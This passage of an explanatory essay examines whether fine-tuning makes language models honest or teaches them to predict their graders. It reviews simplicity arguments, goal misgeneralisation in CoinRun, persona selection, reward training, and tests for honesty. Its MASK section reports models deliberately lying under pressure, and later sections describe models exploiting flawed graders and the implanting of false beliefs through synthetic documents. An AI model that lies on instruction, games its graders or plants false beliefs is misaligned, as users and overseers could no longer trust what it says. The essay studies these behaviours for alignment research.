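2. Fill in the rest of the world model, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of trusted questions. This would normally cost N/2 bits, but the condition rules out every model of people who use words incorrectly. If only one in 2^10,000 candidate models uses them correctly, it saves 10,000 bits.

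The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human-predicting policy alone, because specifying the honest translation saves as many bits in describing how people talk as it uses. To break this tie, Christiano adds questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a more careful process, with extra cameras or help from AI, gets right. A model that predicts ordinary labellers then no longer fits the data.

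But a model that predicts the careful process still fits the training data. Christiano hopes that this process would be harder to represent, and assigns it 2,000 bits in his example. Answering honestly then takes fewer bits in total, N + 1,000 rather than N + 2,000, under assumptions that he calls "somewhat-heroic".

Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on these ideas, first asks in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) whether the human-predicting policy has an advantage over the honest one that needs removing. A world model that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language, which the honest policy could reuse. This reuse might fail if the model represents people as collections of neurons, which would make word meanings hard to extract, or if the reusable part includes people's mistakes.

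Assuming there is an advantage, Hubinger identifies three problems with the two-stage proposal:

- **Bit-splitting:** the calculation assumes a particular division of the parameters between the two stages, and specifying that division may cost bits too.
- **Composition:** a human-predicting model can use the condition for another purpose, such as requiring its world model to be consistent. An honest model that does the same may find that the two savings overlap, leaving too little to pay for its translation.
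- **Dataset conditioning:** the condition could require the model to predict one half of each training input from the other half. This might give a human-predicting model most of its world knowledge for free.

Checking the condition on all possible inputs, and not only the training data, would help with dataset conditioning but creates further problems:

- **Understandability checking:** the outputs should agree only on questions that people can understand, and a rule for identifying those questions may be complicated.
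- **Event avoidance:** the model of people can be distorted so that events that are hard to describe never happen. For example, it might assume that nobody would ever choose to live for a million years.
- **Rocks for brains:** if the modelled people understand nothing, there are no questions on which the outputs have to agree. The condition is then trivially true and saves no bits.

Hubinger considers the dataset conditioning objection essentially fatal to the original version of the scheme, and the rocks for brains objection essentially fatal to the revised one. A possible fix is to require agreement only on basic facts about the world, if a simple rule could pick those out without referring to people. His objections to this scheme don't show that honesty is hard to learn by other means. The arguments in both posts also rely on an idealised bias towards simple programs, which may differ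 a lot from the biases of real neural networks.

### The case for optimism

The best reason to expect honesty is that a language model learned most of what it knows from text written by people. Unlike the imagined AI that represents a room atom by atom, it already represents many facts in roughly human concepts, so translating them may be easy. Predicting the labellers requires much of the same knowledge, plus an account of where each labeller goes wrong. If their mistakes have little in common, that account could take more bits to describe than it saves in fitting the labels, and honest answering would be simpler and fit nearly as well. This argument is weaker for mistakes that most labellers share, and for anything a future model understands in terms that people don't have.

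Label errors may also be easier to deal with than the 970-to-1,000 comparison suggests. Christiano proposes having people compare pairs of the model's answers and training only on pairs where they are confident that one is better. Suppose they would misjudge 30 pairs out of 1,000 but are unsure about 28 of those. Leaving out the pairs they are unsure about leaves only two misjudged pairs in the training data.

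A labeller's wrong judgement favours the human-predicting policy only if the model had the information to judge correctly and could predict the mistake. In Christiano's example, a labeller counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model has no information about the hidden chair either, the wrong label doesn't push it towards dishonesty. Comparisons also need not reward the labeller's exact wording, which removes another advantage of predicting people.

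If the filter let no predictable errors through, reward would no longer favour the human-predicting policy. The two policies would then score equally, and simplicity and the other influences above would determine which one was learned. The filter also can't remove mistakes that people make confidently, as believers in the arthritis myth would.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have observed a similar tie in much simpler systems. They call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand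 end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, and it wasn't obvious which one the agent would learn to follow. When they then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The preference for colour must therefore have come from the network and the way it learned.

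*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the definition to any kind of machine learning and requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In question answering, a model would meet this definition only if it could give the true answer but instead gave the one its graders would accept, so a model that simply didn't know the answer would not count.

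CoinRun is good evidence that correct rewards don't guarantee the intended goal, but weak evidence about how often language models learn to predict their graders. Its agents learned from pixels, with no prior information about what a coin was for, whereas pretraining gives a language model a great deal of information about what people mean by a truthful answer. The 2% result is encouraging because it suggests that a few examples on which the policies differ can have a large effect. For a language model, those examples would be questions that the usual graders get wrong but somebody else can answer. Researchers can create them by planting known errors, but not on topics where nobody knows the answer.

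### Does the model want the reward?

It is tempting to describe the human-predicting policy as a model that wants its grader's approval. Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argues that this confuses the training signal with the result of training. In a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each sampled answer y changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

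where α is the step size, r the reward and b a baseline such as the average reward. The reward controls how much the update strengthens or weakens the computations that led to y. It needn't appear anywhere in the model's input, and the model needn't represent it at all. A model that earns points for correct answers may become better at recalling facts without acquiring any goal that concerns points.

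As with sycophancy, reward training does little to reinforce answers that the model rarely writes, even when label errors favour them. Suppose a model gives the arthritis myth with probability p = 0.001, and a mistaken grader gives the myth one point and the correct answer zero. The average push on the log-odds of the myth is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. In imitation training with the myth as the label, the push is 1 − p, or 0.999, about a thousand times stronger, although GRPO narrows the gap by rescaling its rewards. Honest habits formed early could therefore survive some mistaken rewards, even though the human-predicting policy would score higher.

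Turner's argument isn't a general reason to expect honesty, however. If training a model on approval needn't make it want approval, rewarding true answers needn't make it committed to truth. He also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above all else. The update rule alone doesn't establish this, since a model that knows about its training might reason about what earns reward, and training would then strengthen that reasoning whenever it earned reward.

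### Two meanings of "objective"

Part of the difficulty is that "the model's objective" has two meanings. It can mean a pattern that predicts the model's behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues call the behavioural objective. "Go right" is an objective in this sense because it predicts where the CoinRun agent will run. The phrase can also mean something represented inside the model that drives its choices, as when a chess program compares moves by estimating how likely each is to win. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate this second kind of objective.

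CoinRun also shows why it is risky to infer what an agent will do from its estimates of reward. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses the moves, alongside a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, past the point the critic valued most. The critic guides the actor's training but doesn't choose its moves, so the two could learn different things. Someone looking only at the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

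A language model could follow the human-predicting policy in two ways. It might have habits, such as agreeing with professors and repeating common myths, that happen to match what its graders accept. Or it might estimate what the grader believes and choose its answer accordingly. If the prompt described a grader with unusual beliefs, a model that estimates beliefs would adapt its answers to them, while a model with fixed habits might not. The difference also matters for probes meant to find the honest answer in a model's activations, because a model that repeats a myth out of habit may never have worked out the honest answer.

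## Does fine-tuning create truthfulness or select a truthful character the model already had?

Web text comes from many kinds of speaker, including doctors, conspiracy theorists and novelists. A model that predicts this text well has to work out which kind of speaker it is continuing. On one view, fine-tuning mostly chooses among speakers that the model can already play. If s stands for a kind of speaker, the model's answer y to a prompt x comes from a mixture:

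$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(y\mid x, s)$$

Fine-tuning that selects a speaker changes the weights P(s | x) but not P(y | x, s), which is what each speaker would say.

Selection would explain how a few examples can change a model's behaviour on every topic. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 20% on a truthful speaker and 80% on one who repeats myths, and each training answer is three times as likely to come from the truthful speaker. A learner that follows Bayes' rule triples the odds of the truthful speaker with each example, so five examples raise that speaker's weight to 98%. The new weight applies to every topic, including those the examples never mentioned.

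### Two tests of the persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, that let a model group them into a truthful "persona" and answer as its members would. They tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, with questions from TruthfulQA.

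Joshi and colleagues first trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca wrote any of it. The best probe reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. It beat random guessing in five of the six largest question categories. This is consistent with the model picking a persona while reading the question, but it is weak evidence. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe may be detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it. It could also be detecting that the question is hard for the model.

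For the second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. They also tried false answers and two ordinary question sets, and tested every version on a second collection of misconceptions. The table gives the share of answers that they judged truthful by hand:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA | Second collection |
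|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Truthfulness also improved on categories left out of the training data, and training on 20% of the questions worked about as well as training on 80%. Both results are what we would expect from selection. But on the second collection, the gain from training on true answers was well within the margin of error of about 11 points. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so a style policy that had learned to debunk things would also do well on the held-out questions. The best evidence of transfer is that training on false answers clearly made the model less truthful on both collections.

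### Who agrees with whom

Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented speakers. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. In the other version, each speaker was right about a different set of operators.

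The researchers then added new speakers and showed the model how they used only three of the four operators. When the training data contained a truthful group, the model predicted that a new speaker who had been truthful so far would use the true meaning of the fourth operator. Without such a group, it predicted that even the most truthful new speaker would use the false meaning, because the most similar speaker in the training data did.

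Probes recovered the true answer from the model's activations with 92–100% accuracy and the false answer with 79–96% accuracy. The same method recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. The model therefore seems to have computed both answers and then chosen one to suit the speaker. If language models do the same with common myths, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they choose.

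However, because the researchers assigned truth at random, the model can't have learned anything about truth beyond who agrees with whom. On the web, truthful sources agree partly because they describe the same world, but followers of a conspiracy theory agree too. A model that selects speakers who sound authoritative and agree with one another will repeat the mistakes they share.

### Is fine-tuning mostly about format?

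*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, made a broader claim, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

Later results support this better for safety than for truthfulness. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that base models became safe and non-toxic when given only the superficial part of what alignment had taught their fine-tuned versions, which is roughly a change in wording. But they still did worse than the fully aligned models on TruthfulQA and school mathematics, so choosing a truthful answer seems to take more than a change in wording.

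*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis was originally stated without defining "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Its supporters have also relied on different kinds of evidence, showing that a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a few parameters, or with a good prompt. The paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

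Counting bits, as in the earlier comparison of policies, shows why the definition matters. Choosing one of a thousand speakers takes about 10 bits. Teaching a model one birthday it doesn't know takes about 8.5 bits, so teaching it a thousand takes about 8,500. By this measure, selecting a persona is superficial, unlike adding knowledge. This is consistent with the models that copied ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge.

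### Imitation and reward training under a new rule

If supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both only selected a format, they should generalise similarly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared them in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right".

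The researchers took a model that had already had some imitation training, then gave it either more imitation or reward training with the same amount of computation. The table shows success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, both under the new rule:

| | Starting model | More imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
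| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A score of 1.3% suggests that the imitation-trained model kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions in the prompt. But Chu and colleagues didn't test truthfulness, and the model could also revise its answers during reward training after feedback from a checker. In the text card game, the reward-trained model gained about 6 points under the new rule with ten checked attempts, but only 0.5 with one. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the feedback and revision.

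Reward training also depended on the imitation training that came before it. Without imitation training, the base model rambled and never improved, and when a model had far too much of it, reward training couldn't restore its performance under the new rule. The difference between the methods may also come partly from the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap in vision-language models by filtering the examples used for imitation.

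### Does reward training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reward training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

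$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is about 1%, but its average pass@256 is 61%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model solves the first problem much more reliably but can no longer solve the second.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, reward-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least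 one answer with valid reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

Pass@k is weaker evidence of factual knowledge. In 256 attempts at a birthday, a model can guess the right date by luck, as with the lenient labels in the TruthRL comparison, and the answer has no chain of reasoning to check. A true answer among a model's samples therefore doesn't show that the model knew it.

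Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, replied that the result may not hold when a model can use tools. They gave Qwen2.5 7B a search tool and trained one copy by imitation and another with rewards, using 200 questions. They tested both on 100 questions that required using the result of one search to choose the next. Within 64 attempts, the reward-trained model solved five questions that the original model hadn't and failed one that it had solved. The imitation-trained model gained three and lost seven.

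The gain over the original model could easily be chance, since the reward-trained model also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems, which it hadn't trained on. The reward-trained model's advantage over the imitation-trained model is more convincing, because it solved nine questions the other couldn't and missed only one the other could. Zhai and colleagues explain the improvement as a shift towards strategies the original model already had.

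Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand:

- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within reach.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training taught a model to chain three to five calculations if it had first seen examples of two-step chains. Without those examples, it didn't improve, even though it could do each calculation separately. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that reward training could teach such combinations.
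- *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes long training runs that solved some difficult new problems but levelled off on others.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reward training can amplify it. If the model has every necessary skill but never combines them, there may be nothing to reward, but a few examples of the combination can help. If the model lacks a skill, it needs to learn it first.

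We can apply the same scheme to truthfulness. If a model already has some tendency to reject a myth, training only needs to amplify that tendency. Admitting ignorance at the right moments requires the model to combine two skills, recognizing uncertainty and saying "I don't know". A model that has both but never uses them together may need a few examples before rewards can help, which is close to Schulman's proposal. The schoolteacher's birth year is missing from the model, and rewarding unaided guesses is a very poor way to supply it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly attributes new abilities to search, interaction or new information, with reward as only one part of the process.

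### What changes inside the model?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the activations of base models with those of their fine-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They looked at four things:

- **Knowledge:** both versions stored facts in nearly the same places. Activations copied from the base model into the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, so fine-tuning had kept the old representations and added new ones.
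- **Truthfulness:** a probe trained to separate true from false statements in the base Llama model was 81 to 99% accurate on the final one, within four points of a probe trained on the final model itself.
- **Refusal:** fine-tuning changed this much more. Adding the final Llama model's own "refusal direction" to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.
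- **Confidence:** the neurons thought to regulate confidence were largely the same, so they don't explain why fine-tuned models are more confident.

The result for truthfulness fits the selection view, because the final models still distinguish true statements from false ones much as the base models did. But the statements were simple, such as which country a city is in. A model may also represent the truth without reporting it, as the shop assistant trained on customer satisfaction did. And because the final models had been through every stage of fine-tuning, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward training.

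*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reward training on school mathematics. Bangera and Gupta planted errors in the model's worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from its activations. The probes worked about equally well at every stage, and the clearest change was at the final answer. However, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain, and they did not examine the model before step 200.

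*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers evidence for the opposite view. It identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were barely active early in reward training but became significant by the end. Both findings can be right, since a model could learn new ways to reason without getting better at recognising arithmetic errors.

### When reward training goes past any human speaker

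A 2026 argument is that weak reward training amplifies a helpful or careful persona from pretraining, while strong reward training reinforces whatever earns reward, even if no human-like speaker would do it. The main evidence offered is that under strong reward pressure, the reasoning that models write before answering can become harder to read and less faithful to how they reached the answer.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how such a transition could happen. Suppose the reference model gives a truthful speaker's answer 60% of the time, a careless speaker's answer 39.9% of the time, and a strange answer that no person would write 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that a flawed grader scores these answers 1, 0 and 2, respectively.

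| Penalty weight β | Truthful | Careless | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% |

Moderate training seems to select a truthful persona, but stronger training with the same grader almost eliminates that persona. The base model could already produce the strange answer, so a result like that of Yue and colleagues doesn't show that training will avoid it. Amplifying what a model can already produce may still lead to behaviour it almost never showed before.

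This argument is a reason to worry more about flawed graders than about strong training itself. With an accurate grader, the highest-scoring answers would be true, and a model that went beyond human speakers could do so by dropping their mistakes. Unreadable reasoning also doesn't show that the final answers have become less truthful. The argument doesn't establish where the transition lies or how to measure it.

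### Can a model be truthful by imitation?

If a model imitates a careful speaker who has exactly the model's knowledge, it is also following the honest policy, because its own knowledge determines the answers.

No real author knows exactly the same things as the model. Pretraining can therefore supply the careful manner, but fine-tuning has to connect it to this particular model's knowledge. Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that imitation can do this if the examples answer "I don't know" to the questions that the model gets wrong. So for ordinary questions, the distinction between creating and selecting truthfulness matters less than it first seems, because fine-tuning can select the truthful character and also create its connection to what the model knows.

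A model playing a truthful character could respond to pressure differently from one with a truthful objective, meaning something inside it that favours true answers whichever character it plays. Careful people sometimes give way to a confident expert or an insistent customer, and a model that imitates them well would too. A model with a truthful objective should change its answer only when the user's reply contains evidence. The models that abandoned correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?" fail this test, although a model that pursued truth imperfectly might also fail it.

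Unusual contexts could also help distinguish selecting a truthful character from creating a truthful objective. In the earlier example, five training answers raised the probability of the truthful speaker to 98%. If a prompt then looks like a conspiracy forum, and such text is 100 times as likely to come from the speaker who repeats myths, that probability falls to 38%. A model with a truthful objective would keep making the same factual claims, though it could still write fiction on request.

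The difference matters most where no human speaker is a good model of truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that, on their hypothesis, truthfulness shouldn't generalise to contexts where the training data contain no truthful statements. If no person could detect the tampering in ARC's vault, a model imitating the best-informed human would give the same answer as the human simulator. Its truthful character would then have become a policy of predicting what a human would say, even though the model's parameters hadn't changed.

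## Which behavioural tests can separate the policies?

A behavioural test can separate two policies only if they would answer it differently. Questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" can't separate the style policy, the human-predicting policy and the honest policy, however many are asked, because all three give the correct answer, "Canberra" in this case. The tester therefore has to work out beforehand what each policy would say. For the human-predicting policy, the tester needs to know something about the people who graded the training answers, since a model that predicts doctors will behave differently from one that predicts crowd workers.

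### Does abstention follow knowledge?

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 600 of 1,000 questions, and each says "I don't know" 310 times:

| | Abstains on 600 known questions | Abstains on 400 unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (5%) | 280 (70%) | 310 |
| Model B | 186 (31%) | 124 (31%) | 310 |

The overall abstention rate is 31% for both. Only the split shows that Model A's abstentions follow its knowledge.

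An honest policy produces a split like Model A's. A style policy that has learned how often good answers contain "I don't know" produces one like Model B's. But a style policy might also abstain whenever a question sounds obscure, and it would look like Model A if the unknown questions sounded more obscure than the known ones. The two groups of questions should therefore sound equally obscure. For example, they could all ask for the birth years of minor nineteenth-century politicians, only some of whom the model has learned about.

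The human-predicting policy is harder to detect with this test, because it also abstains on unknown questions if its graders could check the answers and penalised errors. A good split is therefore mainly evidence against a style policy. This applies to the split Kang and colleagues got by matching "I don't know" labels to unfamiliar questions, and to TruthRL's high abstention on questions that almost no method could answer.

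The tester also has to sort the questions into known and unknown, preferably by telling the model to give its best guess after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning may have damaged some of its knowledge. Random sorting errors shrink a real difference between the groups but don't create a false one. If a random 20% of each group is missorted, Model A will seem to abstain on 14% of known questions and 52% of unknown ones, while Model B will still show 31% for both.

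### Hesitant truths and fluent falsehoods

True answers in training data are usually well written, so a model that judges answers by their polish can appear to judge them by their truth. A tester can separate the two by writing a true and a false answer to each question, each in a hesitant and a fluent version, and asking the model to accept or reject each one. For the capital of Australia, the hesitant true answer might be "I might be misremembering, but maybe Canberra?" and the fluent false one "Sydney, the seat of the federal government since 1901".

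| Answer | Honest policy | Style policy | Human-predicting policy, if graders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and fluent | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| True and hesitant | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| False and fluent | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| False and hesitant | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The three policies differ only in the middle two rows. In those rows the last two columns are the same, so the test also needs questions that the graders could check to tell those two policies apart. On these questions, the human-predicting policy gives the same answer as the honest one, while the style policy still favours the fluent answer.

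A real model will probably respond to both truth and style. Suppose it accepts 95%, 80%, 35% and 10% of the answers in the four rows. Truth then raises acceptance by 65 percentage points on average, and fluency raises it by 20. The effect of fluency isn't necessarily a fault, because a confident tone is some evidence of knowledge to a reader who doesn't know the answer. The tester should therefore use questions that the model can answer unaided.

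Writing answers is also a different task from judging them. One can test it by asking the model to answer the same question hesitantly and then with authority. The honest policy changes the wording but keeps the facts the same. The style policy may supply a birth year for the village schoolteacher when the prompt asks for an authoritative tone.

### Questions that people get wrong

Common misconceptions can separate the honest policy from the human-predicting one if the tester can show that the model has learned the truth. For example, a model fits the human-predicting policy if it repeats the knuckle-cracking myth in casual conversation but gives the correct fact when writing for a rheumatology textbook. A model that repeats the myth in every context may not have learned the fact, and one that is right in every context could be following either policy, because its graders may have known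 the fact. The best questions are therefore those the model's graders got wrong. A list of famous myths is a poor substitute if the graders were well educated.

A style policy that debunks anything resembling folklore would get the myths right. The test should include an equal number of true folk claims, such as that bananas ripen faster in a paper bag. With 50 of each, this policy would score 100% on the myths and 0% on the true claims. The human-predicting policy fails on the myths its graders believe and the true claims they doubt.

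The testers also have to be right. Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher pick the true answer from a pair for 100 of the TruthfulQA questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on seven. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. But if the testers share a misconception with the graders, the test will mark the honest policy wrong and the human-predicting policy right.

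### Planting errors in the training labels

A tester who doesn't know what the graders got wrong can create a known mistake. Suppose the tester collects questions about remedies that the model already answers correctly, and labels them with the answers of a person who believes that every plant-based remedy works. The tester then fine-tunes the model on these labels mixed with many correct ones, and asks it about remedies that were not in the training data.

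The honest policy answers the new questions correctly, while the human-predicting policy extends the mistake to them. A model that has only memorised the labels repeats the errors only on the training questions. A style policy might also extend the mistake if a word such as "herbal" triggers an approving answer, so some of the new questions should name the plant without using any such word. The tester should also train another copy of the model with the same number of random errors, to measure how much harm comes from label noise alone. Varying the share of planted errors would then show how large it must be to displace the honest policy.

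An experiment by Kang and colleagues comes close to this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. When tested on new questions, the model still favoured the correct letter for familiar ones, but for unfamiliar ones its probabilities moved towards half B and half C, whatever the correct answer was. So a pattern in the labels can reappear on new questions when the model doesn't know the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that knows the answer would repeat a grader's mistake, which the remedy test is meant to check.

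Even a clear result needs interpretation, because the training may have changed what the model believes about plants. It would then be honest but deluded. (Researchers also train models to err on cue as test cases for probes, where the same doubt arises.)

### Pressure to contradict a belief

Another approach is to ask for a model's belief in a neutral setting, then give it a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples, 500 of which they kept private so that they could detect overfitting. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

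1. A prompt written by a person puts pressure on the model to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the proposition three times. For yes/no propositions, two related questions check that its answers fit together.
3. Another language model extracts the claim made in each answer, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts a stable belief, it counts as a lie.

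The researchers avoided prompts with claims of new evidence, because such claims could change the model's belief. They also avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe", which make a prompt look like a test.

The honest policy makes the same claim in both settings. The style policy writes whatever that kind of document usually contains, so its press statement will probably be reassuring. The human-predicting policy lies if its graders rewarded following instructions even when that meant lying, and tells the truth if they penalised lies.

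Ten well-known models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No model in the main comparison openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). In an Alignment Forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

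Two checks support the automatic labels. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, and its reports of lying matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases.

The headline honesty score can mislead because it counts every example without a lie, including those where the model evades or has no stable belief. Suppose that out of 100 examples a model has no stable belief on 30, evades 10, tells the truth on 20 and lies on 40. Its score is 60%, but it lies on 57% of the 70 examples where it has a stable belief. A model with no beliefs would score 100%. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25 to 35% of responses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore also gives a normalised score that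 leaves out examples where the model's knowledge is unclear. Lies of omission also count as evasion, according to one of the researchers in a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, so the shop assistant's misleading but true claims would not lower the score.

### How do newer models do on MASK?

Scores on Scale Labs' private questions range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 45%. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, but a higher reasoning setting did not raise the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which was 50% on low and 47% on high. In the Code World Model report, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% and the others scored about 45%.

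*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results, lists 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the claim to be low in harm.

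SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a lie rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a modified version of the test that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. These figures therefore can't be compared with the original scores. The modification addresses a real problem, since a model that writes a one-sided press statement on request may be playing a role. But the statement could still deceive its readers, and deciding which role-play is obvious takes judgement.

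High scores have become harder to interpret for two other reasons. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the pressure prompts to defeat seven particular models, all from the generation of Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. That may favour later models, much as the filtering of TruthfulQA put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Developers also train models not to lie, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training reduced lying. If graders penalise lies told under pressure, the human-predicting policy will avoid them too, at least in situations like those in training. So we can no longer infer much from a high score about which policy produced it, although a low score, allowing for role-play, is still evidence against an honest policy.

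It also isn't clear how far the results carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 vision-language models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game, and found no significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and lying is part of the game. Still, MASK scores don't seem to measure how well a model can deceive.

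### How deeply does a model hold a claim?

The remedy test left open whether training had changed the model's beliefs or only its answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests for this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They looked at whether the model used the claim in related work and whether it kept the claim when challenged:

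- **Use:** the model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. The last two never mention the cake temperature, but the answers should depend on it.
- **Challenge:** the researchers told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and asked for its real view. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

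One study compared three ways of implanting a fact. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the claim in its work but often dropped it when challenged. After direct editing of its parameters, the model mostly failed to apply the claim to related tasks. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The model applied most claims implanted this way to related tasks and kept them when challenged. Having a second model, Qwen3 32B, reason for longer before answering made little difference.

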